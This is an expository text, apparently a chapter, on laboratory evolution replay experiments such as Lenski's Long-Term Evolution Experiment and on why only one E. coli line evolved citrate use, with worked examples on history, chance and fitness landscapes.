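Parasites are the most extreme examples. An adult tapeworm lives in the intestine of another animal and absorbs digested food through its skin. It has no eyes, mouth or gut, and most of its body consists of segments packed with reproductive organs. Few organs are more widely useful to animals than a gut, but the tapeworm doesn't need one because its host digests the food.

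## Replay experiments with microbes

Biologists have now performed many small versions of the thought experiment that Gould considered impossible to perform. They mostly use bacteria and yeasts, which reproduce within hours and live in huge numbers in a small flask. Many microbes also survive freezing, so a laboratory can keep a population's ancestors and revive them years later. Catalogues of convergence don't show how many populations faced the same conditions, but in these experiments researchers know the exact number and what happened to each population.

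### Three designs

Blount and colleagues distinguish three kinds of experiment. In a parallel replay, researchers start several identical populations, keep them in identical conditions and compare the results. This tests for what Beatty called unpredictability.

An analytic replay restarts evolution from frozen samples of a population that has done something unusual. Researchers thaw ancestors from several points in the population's past, let them evolve again and count how often the same thing happens. If it happens only in populations restarted from later samples, some earlier change must have made it possible or more likely. In one such experiment, researchers investigated why one lineage of bacteria had displaced another in the same flask, although its early members had been less fit than their rivals. They restarted evolution from four early clones and found that those from the winning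 lineage were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits.

Historical difference experiments test for causal dependence. Populations first develop different histories, in the laboratory or in the wild, and researchers then move them all to the same new environment.

### The Long-Term Evolution Experiment

The best-known parallel replay is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski started at the University of California, Irvine, on 24 February 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. All descend from one clone, although six carry a mutation that changes the colour of their colonies on a test plate without affecting their fitness in the experiment. The LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution* explains that each population began as a single cell and so had no initial genetic variation. The bacteria also do not exchange genes, as Lenski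 notes in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, so selection can act only on new mutations.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* describes how researchers transfer 0.1 ml of each culture to 9.9 ml of fresh medium every 24 hours. Glucose is the limiting nutrient, so the bacteria grow until it runs out and then stop until the next transfer. They must multiply 100-fold to regain their numbers, which takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ generations a day. Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the researchers freeze samples at −80 °C.

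The frozen samples have also let researchers resume the experiment after several interruptions. Lenski took it to Michigan State University in the early 1990s, and the pandemic stopped the transfers for six months in 2020, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. Jeffrey Barrick, a former postdoctoral researcher on the experiment, took it over at the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 and has since moved back to Michigan State. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the team restarted the populations there on 10 September 2025, at 82,000 generations. At the usual pace, they would be near 85,000 by the end of 2026.

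To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain whose colonies have the other colour. They count colonies of each colour, let the mixture grow and count again. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the numbers of evolved cells before and after, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ those of the reference strain, relative fitness is

$$w = \frac{\ln(E_1/E_0)}{\ln(A_1/A_0)}.$$

A value of 1.3 means that the evolved bacteria doubled 1.3 times for every doubling of the reference strain.

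By this measure, all twelve populations have become much fitter than their ancestor, and their fitness has risen along similar curves. All twelve also evolved larger cells. Lenski would have predicted smaller ones, because small cells have more surface area relative to their volume for absorbing scarce food. So a result can be repeatable even when an expert reasoning from general principles would have predicted the opposite.

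Most of *E. coli*'s more than 4,000 genes remain unchanged in most of the lines, but LTEE researchers report three genes in which mutations have spread through every population. The exact mutations differ between populations in almost every case.

In another comparison, researchers measured gene activity across the whole genome in two lines after 20,000 generations. The two lines' gene activity was more alike than either's was to the ancestor's. The team traced the change in one line to a mutation in *spoT*, a gene that affects the activity of many others. Inserting this mutation into the ancestor increased the ancestor's fitness, and eight of the twelve lines had mutations in the same gene. The second line in the comparison had no *spoT* mutation, so some mutation elsewhere must have had much the same effect.

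The lines diverged more in conditions they had not experienced. After 2,000 generations of adapting to glucose, they varied at least ten times as much in their performance on maltose as on glucose, even though maltose is two glucose molecules joined together. Some lines later lost the ability to grow on maltose altogether. The mutations that caused this loss also made the bacteria resistant to a virus called lambda, which none of them had encountered.

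Selection had kept the lines similar in growth on glucose, since that determined which bacteria left descendants. The flasks contained no maltose, so selection did not keep the lines similar in growth on that sugar. Close agreement among the products of selection in old conditions is therefore not a reliable guide to how they will behave in new ones.

Blount and colleagues also report small but persistent differences in fitness between populations, and many populations have split into two or more lineages that coexist. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and one evolved the ability to grow on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the others cannot use when oxygen is present.

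### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Lenski's group used the differences on maltose to measure the effects of history. For *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), Travisano, Mongold and colleagues took one clone from each of the twelve LTEE populations at 2,000 generations. They founded three new populations from each clone and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations in the usual medium, with maltose in place of glucose.

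This design let the researchers estimate three quantities separately. Adaptation is the change in the average across all populations. The effect of chance is the spread among the three replicates from the same founder, since they began identical and lived in identical conditions. The effect of history is the spread among the twelve founders' averages, corrected for the part that chance alone would produce.

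The following invented numbers, for three founders instead of twelve, show the calculation.

| Founder | Fitness on maltose at the start | Fitness of the three replicates at the end | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.17, 1.20, 1.23 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.19, 1.22, 1.25 | 1.22 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.21, 1.24, 1.27 | 1.24 |

The overall average rises from 0.90 to 1.22, so adaptation is 0.32. The replicates from each founder have a standard deviation of 0.03, which is the effect of chance. The three averages at the end have a standard deviation of 0.02. Chance would make averages of three replicates differ a little even if all the founders were the same, so that part has to come off:

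$$\text{history} = \sqrt{0.02^2 - \frac{0.03^2}{3}} = 0.01.$$

At the start, the founders' fitness had a standard deviation of 0.20. In this example, adaptation to maltose has removed nearly all trace of the past. (Taking the square root puts history and chance in the same units as adaptation, so that all three can be compared.)

Results could be very different for another trait in the same populations, such as cell size. Suppose the founders have relative cell sizes of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, their descendants average 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7, and replicates from the same founder have a standard deviation of 0.1. The average change is 0.1, the same as the effect of chance. The effect of history is 0.29, almost as large as the standard deviation of 0.30 among the founders.

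In the experiment, the two traits differed in much this way. The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, but their descendants ended with similar fitness. Cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, depended more on history and chance. Both results come from the same 36 populations, so how much history matters in these bacteria depends on the trait, and in particular on how strongly selection acts on it.

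The sizes of the three effects also depend on the founders, which had been separate for only 2,000 generations, all in the same medium. More varied founders might have kept more of their differences. The average of a trait can also increase without the trait itself being useful. Larger cells could be a side effect of mutations that spread for other reasons.

### Antibiotics and wild strains

Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021), in *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, applied the same method to antibiotic resistance in *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections. Their six founders came from an earlier experiment in which populations of a single clone had evolved for 12 days in rising doses of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, three in biofilms (layers of cells attached to a surface) and three floating freely in liquid. The team started three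 replicates from each founder and exposed them for another 12 days to a new antibiotic, ceftazidime, doubling the dose every three days. They then repeated the experiment with imipenem in place of ceftazidime.

After three days on a low dose of ceftazidime, history accounted for 61.7 percent of the variation in resistance, selection for 30.7 percent and chance for 7.6 percent. By day 12, at eight times that dose, selection's share rose to 47.8 percent and history's fell to 31.4 percent. The final shares for imipenem were similar, at 43.1 percent for selection and 33.2 percent for history. Strong selection reduced the effect of history but did not eliminate it. However, the team set each dose relative to the founder's initial resistance, so more resistant founders faced higher concentrations throughout, which may have helped preserve some of the differences between them.

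Resistance to the old drug, ciprofloxacin, depended much more on history, which explained 75 percent of the variation after the imipenem treatment. Populations with a past in biofilms often lost this resistance as they adapted to a new drug, while those that had always floated freely tended to keep it. As with fitness and cell size in the maltose experiment, history mattered more for the trait that the new environment did not select for directly.

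All six of these founders descended from one clone within a few weeks. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, compared recent differences with much older ones. They started with four wild strains of *E. coli* and called the differences between them deep history. They then made three more versions of each strain, each by adding a single mutation that had proved beneficial in an earlier laboratory experiment, and called these newer differences shallow history. The 16 founders evolved for 2,000 generations in four media, with three replicates of each combination, making 192 populations.

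Chance had little effect, and its contribution was statistically significant in only one case. Deep history had a large effect on final fitness, and in two of the four media it contributed more than adaptation did. Much of that effect reflected the strains' unequal starting fitness. When Smith and colleagues analysed only the change in fitness, the effect of deep history was smaller but still significant in three media, and the effect of shallow history was larger.

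They also asked whether anything about a founder predicted how much it would improve. Many earlier experiments had found diminishing returns, in which fitter populations gain less. This pattern held in 15 of 16 comparisons within wild strains, but not between strains. In three of the four media, the fitter strains tended to improve slightly more, although the correlations were weak. Relatedness also predicted little. Only 3 of 48 tests found that related strains had improved by similar amounts, though each test had limited power to detect such a pattern.

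Evolution in these populations was close to repeatable, but it depended on history. Replicates from one founder reached much the same fitness, so someone who had watched one evolve could have predicted the others quite well. But results from one wild strain were little help in predicting those from another strain of the same species.

### One early change that closed off a route

Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025), in *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, examined how a single early change can limit later evolution. When *E. coli* evolves in culture tubes, one of its usual first steps is to make more of the hair-like appendages that let cells stick together in a film. The film forms at the surface, where there is more oxygen, and some of the bacteria then specialize in living there. The researchers deleted *fimA*, a gene needed for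 the main type of appendage, and compared the altered strain with the intact one. For 91 days, or 215 generations, they kept six populations of each strain in tubes and six in well-shaken flasks, where conditions are nearly uniform.

At first, the deletion helped the altered strain outcompete the intact strain in both kinds of vessel, because making the appendages uses a lot of energy. Over the following weeks, however, the altered populations in tubes hardly improved. Their average fitness relative to their own ancestor reached only 1.04, while the averages for the other three groups were between 1.29 and 1.40. In flasks, where a film brings little benefit, the altered strain adapted about as well as the intact one.

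One possible explanation is that the altered strain had less room to improve because it started out fitter. Patton and colleagues tested this by having the evolved intact populations compete against the altered ancestor, and the evolved populations won. Fitness higher than the altered ancestor's was therefore attainable in tubes, although the difference there was barely statistically significant. None of the altered populations regained the ability to form a film, even though *E. coli* carries eleven other sets of genes, normally switched off, for similar appendages.

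The researchers deleted *fimA* themselves, and evolution cannot easily restore a deleted gene. A natural mutation that switched the gene off might be easier to reverse, and 215 generations is a short time for an alternative to appear. Still, the experiment shows that a beneficial change can later become harmful, and that this depends on the environment, since the deletion held back populations grown in tubes but did no apparent harm to those grown in flasks.

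### Two yeasts in the same conditions

The most distantly related founders in any of these experiments are two species of yeast. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe* evolve for 10,000 generations in the same conditions other researchers had used for budding yeast, the species that bakers and brewers use. They founded 15 populations and lost five to contamination or pipetting errors. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but they diverged so long ago that the shared genes no longer lie in the same order.

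Every surviving population of fission yeast became fitter, and the populations evolved in partly similar ways. The researchers found 19 genes in which mutations had spread through at least two of the ten populations, more than expected by chance. Most of these genes help cells cope with low oxygen or with damage from oxygen by-products. The populations also tended to evolve ways of processing sugar that needed less oxygen, as some wild relatives have done.

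Budding yeast had adapted to the same conditions mainly through other genes, including those for mating and for making adenine, a building block of DNA. It had also improved more, despite starting fitter. This is the opposite of diminishing returns, and it fits Smith and colleagues' finding that the rule holds among close relatives but not more distant ones.

N'Guessan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the two species' evolutionary histories. Budding yeast ferments sugar well without oxygen and can survive the loss of its mitochondrial genes, whereas fission yeast can do neither. Both species lived in lidded, unshaken plates, and the shortage of oxygen there may have been a more serious problem for fission yeast. The same conditions can therefore exert different selection on different organisms. Because the comparison includes only two species, it cannot show which of their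 many differences mattered.

### When the useful variants already exist

In most of these experiments, the populations needed new mutations to adapt. In *Beyond fixation*, Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied fruit flies, which reproduce sexually and carry a lot of inherited variation. One set of populations had evolved for hundreds of generations on a 10-day breeding cycle, which favours fast development and early reproduction. The other had a 28-day cycle. The researchers swapped the conditions for ten populations from each set and followed them as selection reversed.

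The flies that were moved to the short cycle evolved the death rates typical of short-cycle flies within about 143 generations. Those moved in the other direction took about 51 generations to match long-cycle flies. Arnold and colleagues also tracked nearly 1.4 million variable sites in the DNA. Almost 600,000 of them changed differently in the two groups, mostly in opposite directions, and the replicates within each group changed in very similar ways. By the end, they found no site where the transferred populations differed significantly from populations that had always been on the same cycle.

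On this evidence, selection erased the effects of different histories even in the frequencies of individual variants, far more than it did in the maltose experiment. However, the test only counted fairly large differences in frequency, so smaller traces of the past could remain. The populations probably matched so closely because all the flies descended from one original population and had kept many of its variants, some at frequencies too low for ordinary sequencing to detect. Each population numbered only about a thousand flies, too few for useful new mutations to have played much part. Selection made the same variants common again in every replicate, whereas bacteria that start from a single cell depend on new mutations.

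### The level of description

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Thirty-five studies used parallel replays, five used restarts and 14 used founders with different histories, with some using more than one design. Replicates agreed most in fitness, less in other traits, less still in genes and least in the exact mutations. Populations were less likely to converge the longer they had been apart and the more their earlier environments had differed. Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety and did no formal meta-analysis because the experiments were too different, so the survey supports the ranking from fitness to mutations but does not show how often evolution repeats itself at each level.

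Part of the pattern follows from how the levels are defined. Two populations with the same exact mutation must have a mutation in the same gene. But populations can also have different mutations in the same gene, since a gene is hundreds or thousands of DNA letters long and many different changes can disable it or alter what it does. Repetition of genes must therefore be at least as common as repetition of exact mutations, and experiments are needed only to measure the difference.

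No such rule connects genes with traits. Mutations in different genes can have the same effect, as in the two LTEE lines with similar gene activity, and in some of the studies the populations shared mutated genes but differed in their traits. Fitness is a single number that sums up many traits, and selection raises it in every population. Similar fitness is therefore the least surprising kind of repetition, as the LTEE researchers acknowledge, and it provides the least information about what evolved.

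In exceptional cases, evolution repeats itself even in detail. In *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024) followed five populations of *E. coli* that had received no new food since July 2015 and survived on the remains of dead cells. They sequenced 637 bacteria from the first six years. Among bacteria without raised mutation rates, 88.5 percent of the mutations fell in regions that had mutated in at least two populations, although these regions make up only 5.7 percent of the genome. Different populations often mutated at exactly the same site. One mutation founded a lineage in all five populations, and each of these lineages had fallen below detectable levels by day 127.

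Zion and colleagues found signs of contingency in the same data. About a third of the repeatedly mutated regions tended to mutate only in bacteria that already had a particular mutation elsewhere, which suggests that the second mutation was useful only after the first. These are statistical associations, and some may have other causes. If most are real, each step depended heavily on earlier steps, but the populations still evolved alike because those earlier steps were repeatable. This kind of dependence makes evolution hard to predict only if the earlier steps could easily have been different.

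Bons, Chabas and colleagues (2026), in *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment*, followed four populations of a bacteria-infecting virus for 412 generations and sequenced more than 80,000 genomes. The populations mostly ended up with different mixtures of variants, but in several cases the same complete genome evolved independently in more than one population. This happened more often than in simulations without selection. The virus has only about 5,400 letters of DNA, compared with more than four million in *E. coli*, which means that far fewer mutations are possible and the same ones are more likely to recur.

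### Limits of the experiments

Even the LTEE is short by evolutionary standards. Its roughly 80,000 generations would take a large mammal several hundred thousand years, whereas the lineages that evolved camera eyes diverged more than 500 million years ago. Most of the other experiments lasted no more than a few thousand generations. Small differences that have no visible effect over such a period might lead to large ones later, because each mutation can change which others are useful.

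The environments are also much simpler than natural ones. Most of the flasks contain one species and a few kinds of food, and conditions hardly change from day to day. Blount and colleagues suggest that environments with several resources or distinct places to live may give populations more opportunities to diverge. The experiment with tubes and flasks is consistent with that suggestion, but few studies have tested it directly.

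Most of the founders were also close relatives, often descended from a single cell. Repeated evolution among them is comparable to repeated evolution among anole lizards, and provides little evidence about organisms as different as an octopus and a human. The two yeasts share a much older common ancestor, but they provide only one comparison.

Finally, experiments with few replicates can easily miss rare outcomes. If an important change has a one-in-twelve chance of evolving in any given population, an experiment with three replicates would miss it $(11/12)^3$, or about 77 percent, of the time, and the researchers would conclude that chance had little effect. Even twelve replicates would miss it about 35 percent of the time. The ability to grow on citrate evolved in only one of the LTEE's twelve populations, and only after more than 30,000 generations, so a smaller or shorter experiment would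 probably have missed it.

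## Why only one of twelve bacterial lines evolved growth on citrate

Each litre of medium in the LTEE flasks contains about 1,700 micromoles of citrate and only 139 of glucose. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so a bacterium that could grow on citrate would gain about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose provides. Yet it took more than 31,000 generations for any of the twelve populations to evolve this ability, and only one has done so.

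The growth medium contains citrate for reasons unrelated to the experiment. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the recipe to Bernard Davis, who added citrate in the 1940s because it helped penicillin kill growing bacteria. Citrate also helps *E. coli* absorb iron, although a far smaller amount would do. Later laboratories copied the recipe unchanged.

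*E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell, and it can import citrate when there is no oxygen and another food is available. In air, it does not make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. This inability is so consistent that microbiologists use it to identify the species. Blount found only one report published before the LTEE of an *E. coli* mutant that had overcome this inability, by Barry Hall in 1982.

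On 25 January 2003, a researcher noticed that one LTEE flask was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the team discarded the culture and restarted the population from the sample frozen at 33,000 generations. Within three weeks it turned cloudy again. The cells were not contaminants, because they had mutations found only in that population. They could also grow on citrate alone.

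Citrate users had almost disappeared before anyone noticed them. In the frozen samples, they made up about 0.5 percent of the population at 31,500 generations, then 15 percent and 19 percent, but only 1.1 percent at 33,000. The early citrate users hardly grew on citrate, and Blount suspects that other bacteria with a new mutation for using glucose nearly displaced them. Citrate users became the majority only after further mutations improved their use of citrate, and the population then grew several-fold.

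### Rare mutation or necessary history

Blount considered two explanations for the long delay. Growth on citrate might require a single extremely rare mutation that could occur in any population at any time. Or the decisive mutation might work, or even be possible, only in cells that already had certain other mutations. A mutation that makes a later innovation possible or more likely is called a potentiating mutation.

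A single ordinary mutation is unlikely to explain why only one line evolved growth on citrate. Each population had undergone billions of mutations, far more than there are letters in the *E. coli* genome, so every typical single-letter change had probably occurred many times in each population.

The count of one success in twelve cannot decide between the two explanations. Suppose that every population had the same probability $p$ of evolving the trait during the experiment. The ends of the exact 95 percent interval for $p$ are the solutions of

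$$1-(1-p)^{12} = 0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p)^{12} + 12p(1-p)^{11} = 0.025.$$

One success in twelve populations gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 38 percent for the chance that a population evolves growth on citrate. If the chance were at the lower end, one or more successes in twelve would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and researchers would need almost 500 populations to expect a single success. If it were at the upper end, twelve populations would produce four or five successes on average, and one or none would occur only 2.5 percent of the time.

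A better test is an analytic replay, which restarts evolution from samples frozen at different generations. If growth on citrate needs only one very rare mutation, bacteria from every generation should evolve it equally often, but if it also needs an earlier potentiating mutation, bacteria from later generations should evolve it more often.

### The replays

Blount carried out three sets of replays, which he, Borland and Lenski published in 2008. For the first set, he founded 72 populations with clones from twelve points in the successful population's history, starting with the ancestor. They evolved in the usual medium for about 3,700 generations, and four began to use citrate. In the other two sets, he spread cultures on plates where citrate was the only food and watched for new colonies, for 59 days in the second set and 45 days in the third. The third set was by far the largest and tested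 about 40 trillion cells.

| Generation of the founding clone | Flasks | First set of plates | Second set of plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

Of the 3,212 replays, 17 produced new citrate users. None of those 17 replays started before generation 20,000, and 13 started at generation 30,500 or later, although fewer than a third of all replays started that late. Blount tested whether the successful clones came from later generations than expected by chance. The result for the larger set of plates was not statistically significant on its own ($p = 0.08$), but the three sets combined gave $p < 0.0001$.

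The evidence that the trait became more likely is stronger than the evidence about when this happened. If all generations within each set had the same chance of success, all 17 successes would still come from generation 20,000 or later about 2 percent of the time. A constant rate is so implausible because the successes are concentrated in the last few thousand generations.

The replays are more informative than the original count because they compare different starting points over thousands of trials. They can detect a difference in probability even when the probabilities are tiny and poorly known. However, every evolved clone came from the one successful population, so the replays don't show whether the other eleven also had potentiating mutations, and they don't narrow the interval of 0.2 to 38 percent.

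Even the late clones rarely evolved the trait. In further tests, Blount estimated that seven clones that had already produced citrate users did so at a rate of about $6.6 \times 10^{-13}$ per cell per generation, several hundred times lower than the rate of a typical single-letter mutation. The ancestor produced no citrate users in 8.4 trillion cells, which puts its rate below about $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$. The late clones did not have a higher general mutation rate, since they regained the ability to use the sugar arabinose as often as the ancestor did.

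Growth on citrate was therefore contingent in both of Beatty's senses. The earlier mutations made it more likely, but it was still unlikely in any one replay.

### A transporter switched on in air

Blount and his collaborators sequenced the genomes of 29 clones from the population and found that the first citrate users had a duplicated stretch of DNA. It contained *citT*, the gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell. *E. coli* normally keeps this gene switched off in air. The duplication placed one copy next to a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches on the gene beside it. This promoter was active in air, so the bacteria could now use an existing gene to take in citrate there.

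The transporter alone was of little use because it sends out a smaller molecule, such as succinate, for each citrate it brings in. The cell therefore gains six carbon atoms and loses four. Additional copies of the new arrangement improved growth on citrate. Another mutation switched on *dctA*, the gene for a protein that brings succinate back into the cell, which can then exchange it for more citrate.

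Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) report in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* that strains rebuilt with only the duplication and the *dctA* mutation can use all the citrate in the medium. The earlier mutations were therefore not necessary for this ability, but without them the bacteria apparently could not evolve it by this two-step route under LTEE conditions.

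### Useful, harmful, then useful again

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the first step had always been beneficial. The researchers inserted an active copy of *citT* into the ancestor and 24 later clones, then competed each altered clone against a version without the added copy. The table shows the average effects along the lineage that evolved growth on citrate.

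| Clones tested | Effect on fitness | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The early benefit is uncertain, since its interval extends to zero, and even if real, it was probably too small to matter. Early in the experiment, many mutations that improved growth on glucose had larger benefits, so their carriers would have displaced the first citrate users before a second mutation could help them. The first step was then harmful for a long period. By generation 29,000 it was beneficial again, and adaptation to glucose had slowed so much that a gain of 2.4 percent was among the largest available.

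The harmful period began around the time of a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that affects the cell's energy chemistry. All twelve LTEE populations have mutations in this gene, so Leon and colleagues suggest that the others may have entered a similar state. The harm disappeared around the time of mutations in *arcB* and *gltA* that improve growth on acetate, a by-product of growth on glucose. The evidence for these links is mostly their timing, and other mutations occurred in the same periods.

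There is direct evidence for the role of *gltA*. When Quandt and colleagues removed its mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the *citT* duplication became very harmful, because the cells took much longer to start growing after each transfer. If this account is right, selection favoured the *gltA* mutation because it helped the bacteria use acetate, and the mutation made growth on citrate beneficial only by coincidence.

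This account explains the flask replays better than the plate replays. On the plates, citrate was the only food, so a mutant that could use it did not have to compete with cells growing on glucose, and a delay before growth would have mattered little. Leon and colleagues expect such conditions to hide the effects of history. But all five successes in the first set of plates came from clones of generation 32,000 or later. The late clones may also have had mutations that made the transporter work better once it was switched on. Blount's genetic analysis suggested such a mutation, and Leon and colleagues found that their inserted gene was somewhat less active in the ancestor than in a late clone.

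### Citrate users within weeks

Other researchers have obtained citrate users much faster. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew several strains either on citrate alone or on citrate with a little glucose or glycerol. In the mixed media, they moved the bacteria to fresh medium every week instead of every day. They isolated 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. None came from a strain that lacked *citT*. The four mutants they sequenced had the same general kinds of genetic change as the LTEE's citrate users.

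The LTEE's ancestor evolved the trait in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks, although these bacteria still used citrate weakly. K-12, another common laboratory strain, did so in 15 of 16 flasks in the same media. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait's rarity in the LTEE was an artefact of the experimental conditions. They argued that bacteria with extra copies of *citT* have an advantage only after the glucose runs out, and that daily transfers soon bring fresh glucose, on which these bacteria grow more slowly than their rivals.

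Leon and colleagues, who worked in Barrick's laboratory, replied that the faster experiments had removed the conditions under which history matters. When cells can hardly grow without using citrate, even weak growth on it is a large advantage, whatever other mutations the cells have.

Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, described the debate as more about semantics than science. That is fair for the part about whether the citrate users were a new species or had gained "new genetic information". But the two sides were also answering different questions about evolution:

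- **Can the ancestor's descendants evolve growth on citrate at all?** They can, within weeks, if citrate is the main food for long enough.
- **Will they evolve it with fresh glucose every day?** They rarely do, and the replays show that their chances depend on which mutations they already have.

A fast result under direct selection answers the first question but is little evidence on the second. "Artefact" is also a misleading word, because the transfer schedule is part of the environment in which the LTEE bacteria evolve. Wild populations have feeding schedules too, and a trait that evolves easily under one schedule may be rare under another.

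Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, restated the challenge with a calculation. The LTEE's ancestor is an *E. coli* B strain, in which a five-letter deletion has broken the gene *dcuS*. Without a working *dcuS*, the bacteria need a mutation to switch on *dctA*, which *E. coli* K-12 doesn't need. Minnich and Hovde put the chance of activating *citT* at about $10^{-5}$ and that of the *dctA* mutation at about $10^{-9}$. Multiplying these gives a chance of about one in $10^{14}$, and they estimate that the experiment had produced roughly $10^{14}$ cells by generation 33,000. A single success is therefore about what they would expect without any potentiating mutations.

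Their calculation shows that a special history isn't needed to explain the number of successes. But the two probabilities are rough estimates, and one success in twelve is compatible with a very wide range of probabilities. The calculation also assumes that the chance of success is constant over time, which conflicts with the results of the replays. And it leaves out the measured harm of the first step between about 10,000 and 20,000 generations.

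Minnich and Hovde also predict that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve populations would probably have evolved growth on citrate quickly. Researchers could test this by keeping K-12 on the LTEE's daily schedule. If the prediction is right, it would weaken the case that the trait needs rare potentiating mutations in every strain. It would also be an example of what Beatty calls causal dependence, since a small deletion before the experiment began would explain why only one population evolved the trait, and did so late.

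## Why evolving populations repeat or diverge

The citrate users show that a mutation can be harmful at one point in a lineage's history and useful at another, depending on which mutations the lineage already has. This dependence, called epistasis, is a major reason populations that start alike and face the same selection can end up different.

The fitness landscape, an idea that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932, assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. As *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* explains, two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other, and height represents fitness. Selection moves a population uphill from neighbour to neighbour. A genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a peak, and a population can get stuck there even if a higher peak exists elsewhere.

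### A landscape with three mutations

Suppose that only three mutations, A, B and C, are possible, which makes eight genotypes. The table gives invented fitness values for two landscapes.

| Mutations present | Smooth landscape | Landscape with strong epistasis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| B | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| C | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| A and B | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| A and C | 1.14 | 1.12 |
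| B and C | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| A, B and C | 1.20 | 1.05 |

In the smooth landscape, each mutation adds the same amount of fitness regardless of which others are present. The three mutations can occur in six orders, and all six lead uphill to the same peak. Chance may affect which mutation spreads first, but not where the population ends up.

The single mutations have the same fitness in both landscapes, so a researcher could tell the landscapes apart only by testing the mutations together. One measure of the epistasis between A and B is the fitness of the pair minus the fitness expected from adding their separate effects. This is zero in the smooth landscape and $1.02 - 1.10 - 1.06 + 1.00 = -0.14$ in the other, where B increases fitness by 6 percent on its own but reduces it by about 7 percent in bacteria that already have A.

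The landscape with strong epistasis has two peaks, one with A and C (fitness 1.12) and a higher one with B and C (1.20). A population that acquires A first can climb only to the lower peak, and one that acquires B first can climb only to the higher one. One that acquires C first can reach either peak. To move from the lower peak to the higher, a population would have to lose A and gain B, and in either order it would pass through a genotype with a fitness of 1.05 or less.

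We can also work out how often populations reach each peak if we assume that the three mutations arise equally often, and so rarely that one spreads through the population before the next appears. The chance that a mutation is the next to spread is then roughly proportional to its benefit. A spreads first in 50 percent of populations, B in 30 percent and C in 20 percent. After C, adding B brings twice the benefit of adding A, so two thirds of those populations reach the higher peak. About 57 percent of all populations end on the lower peak, because A, the most beneficial first mutation, leads towards it.

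Karkare, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon*, found this kind of divergence among 24 populations of *E. coli* that evolved for 8,000 generations on lactose or on a changing supply of lactose and glucose. The gene *lacI* keeps the genes for using lactose switched off until they are needed. Mutations that disable it arise often, and in lactose they made the ancestor about 8 percent fitter. The mutations spread or became common in 16 populations, but the researchers could not detect them in the other eight.

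When the researchers disabled *lacI* in bacteria from those eight populations, fitness fell by 7 percent on average. The mutation had originally been useful because it shortened the delay before growth after each transfer, but these populations had already shortened the delay in some other way. In one population, the mutation had stopped being beneficial within 500 generations. Both groups reached the same fitness, so in this case the two paths led to fitness peaks of about equal height.

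### What a drawn landscape hides

A fitness landscape drawn on paper has only two horizontal directions. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 3,000 neighbours that differ by one letter, because each letter can change into any of three others. The gene is on a peak only if all 3,000 are less fit. An evolutionary route that seems blocked in two dimensions may have a way round in the others.

*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment that measured the fitness of more than 260,000 versions of an *E. coli* gene involved in antibiotic resistance. The resulting fitness landscape had many local peaks, but many uphill paths led to the highest one. Li and colleagues suggest that the main effect of rugged landscapes may be to make evolution less predictable, by leading different populations to different peaks, rather than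 to trap populations.

Another set of measured landscapes fits that suggestion. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) studied three proteins that control genes by binding to short stretches of DNA. For each protein, they measured how strongly 30,000 DNA sequences regulated a gene. All three landscapes had thousands of peaks, most of them low. The researchers then simulated 1,000 uphill walks from each of 15,000 starting sequences. Depending on the protein, between 23 and 29 percent of the starting sequences led to a high peak in at least one walk. Many of these sequences could reach several high peaks, and chance determined which one a walk reached.

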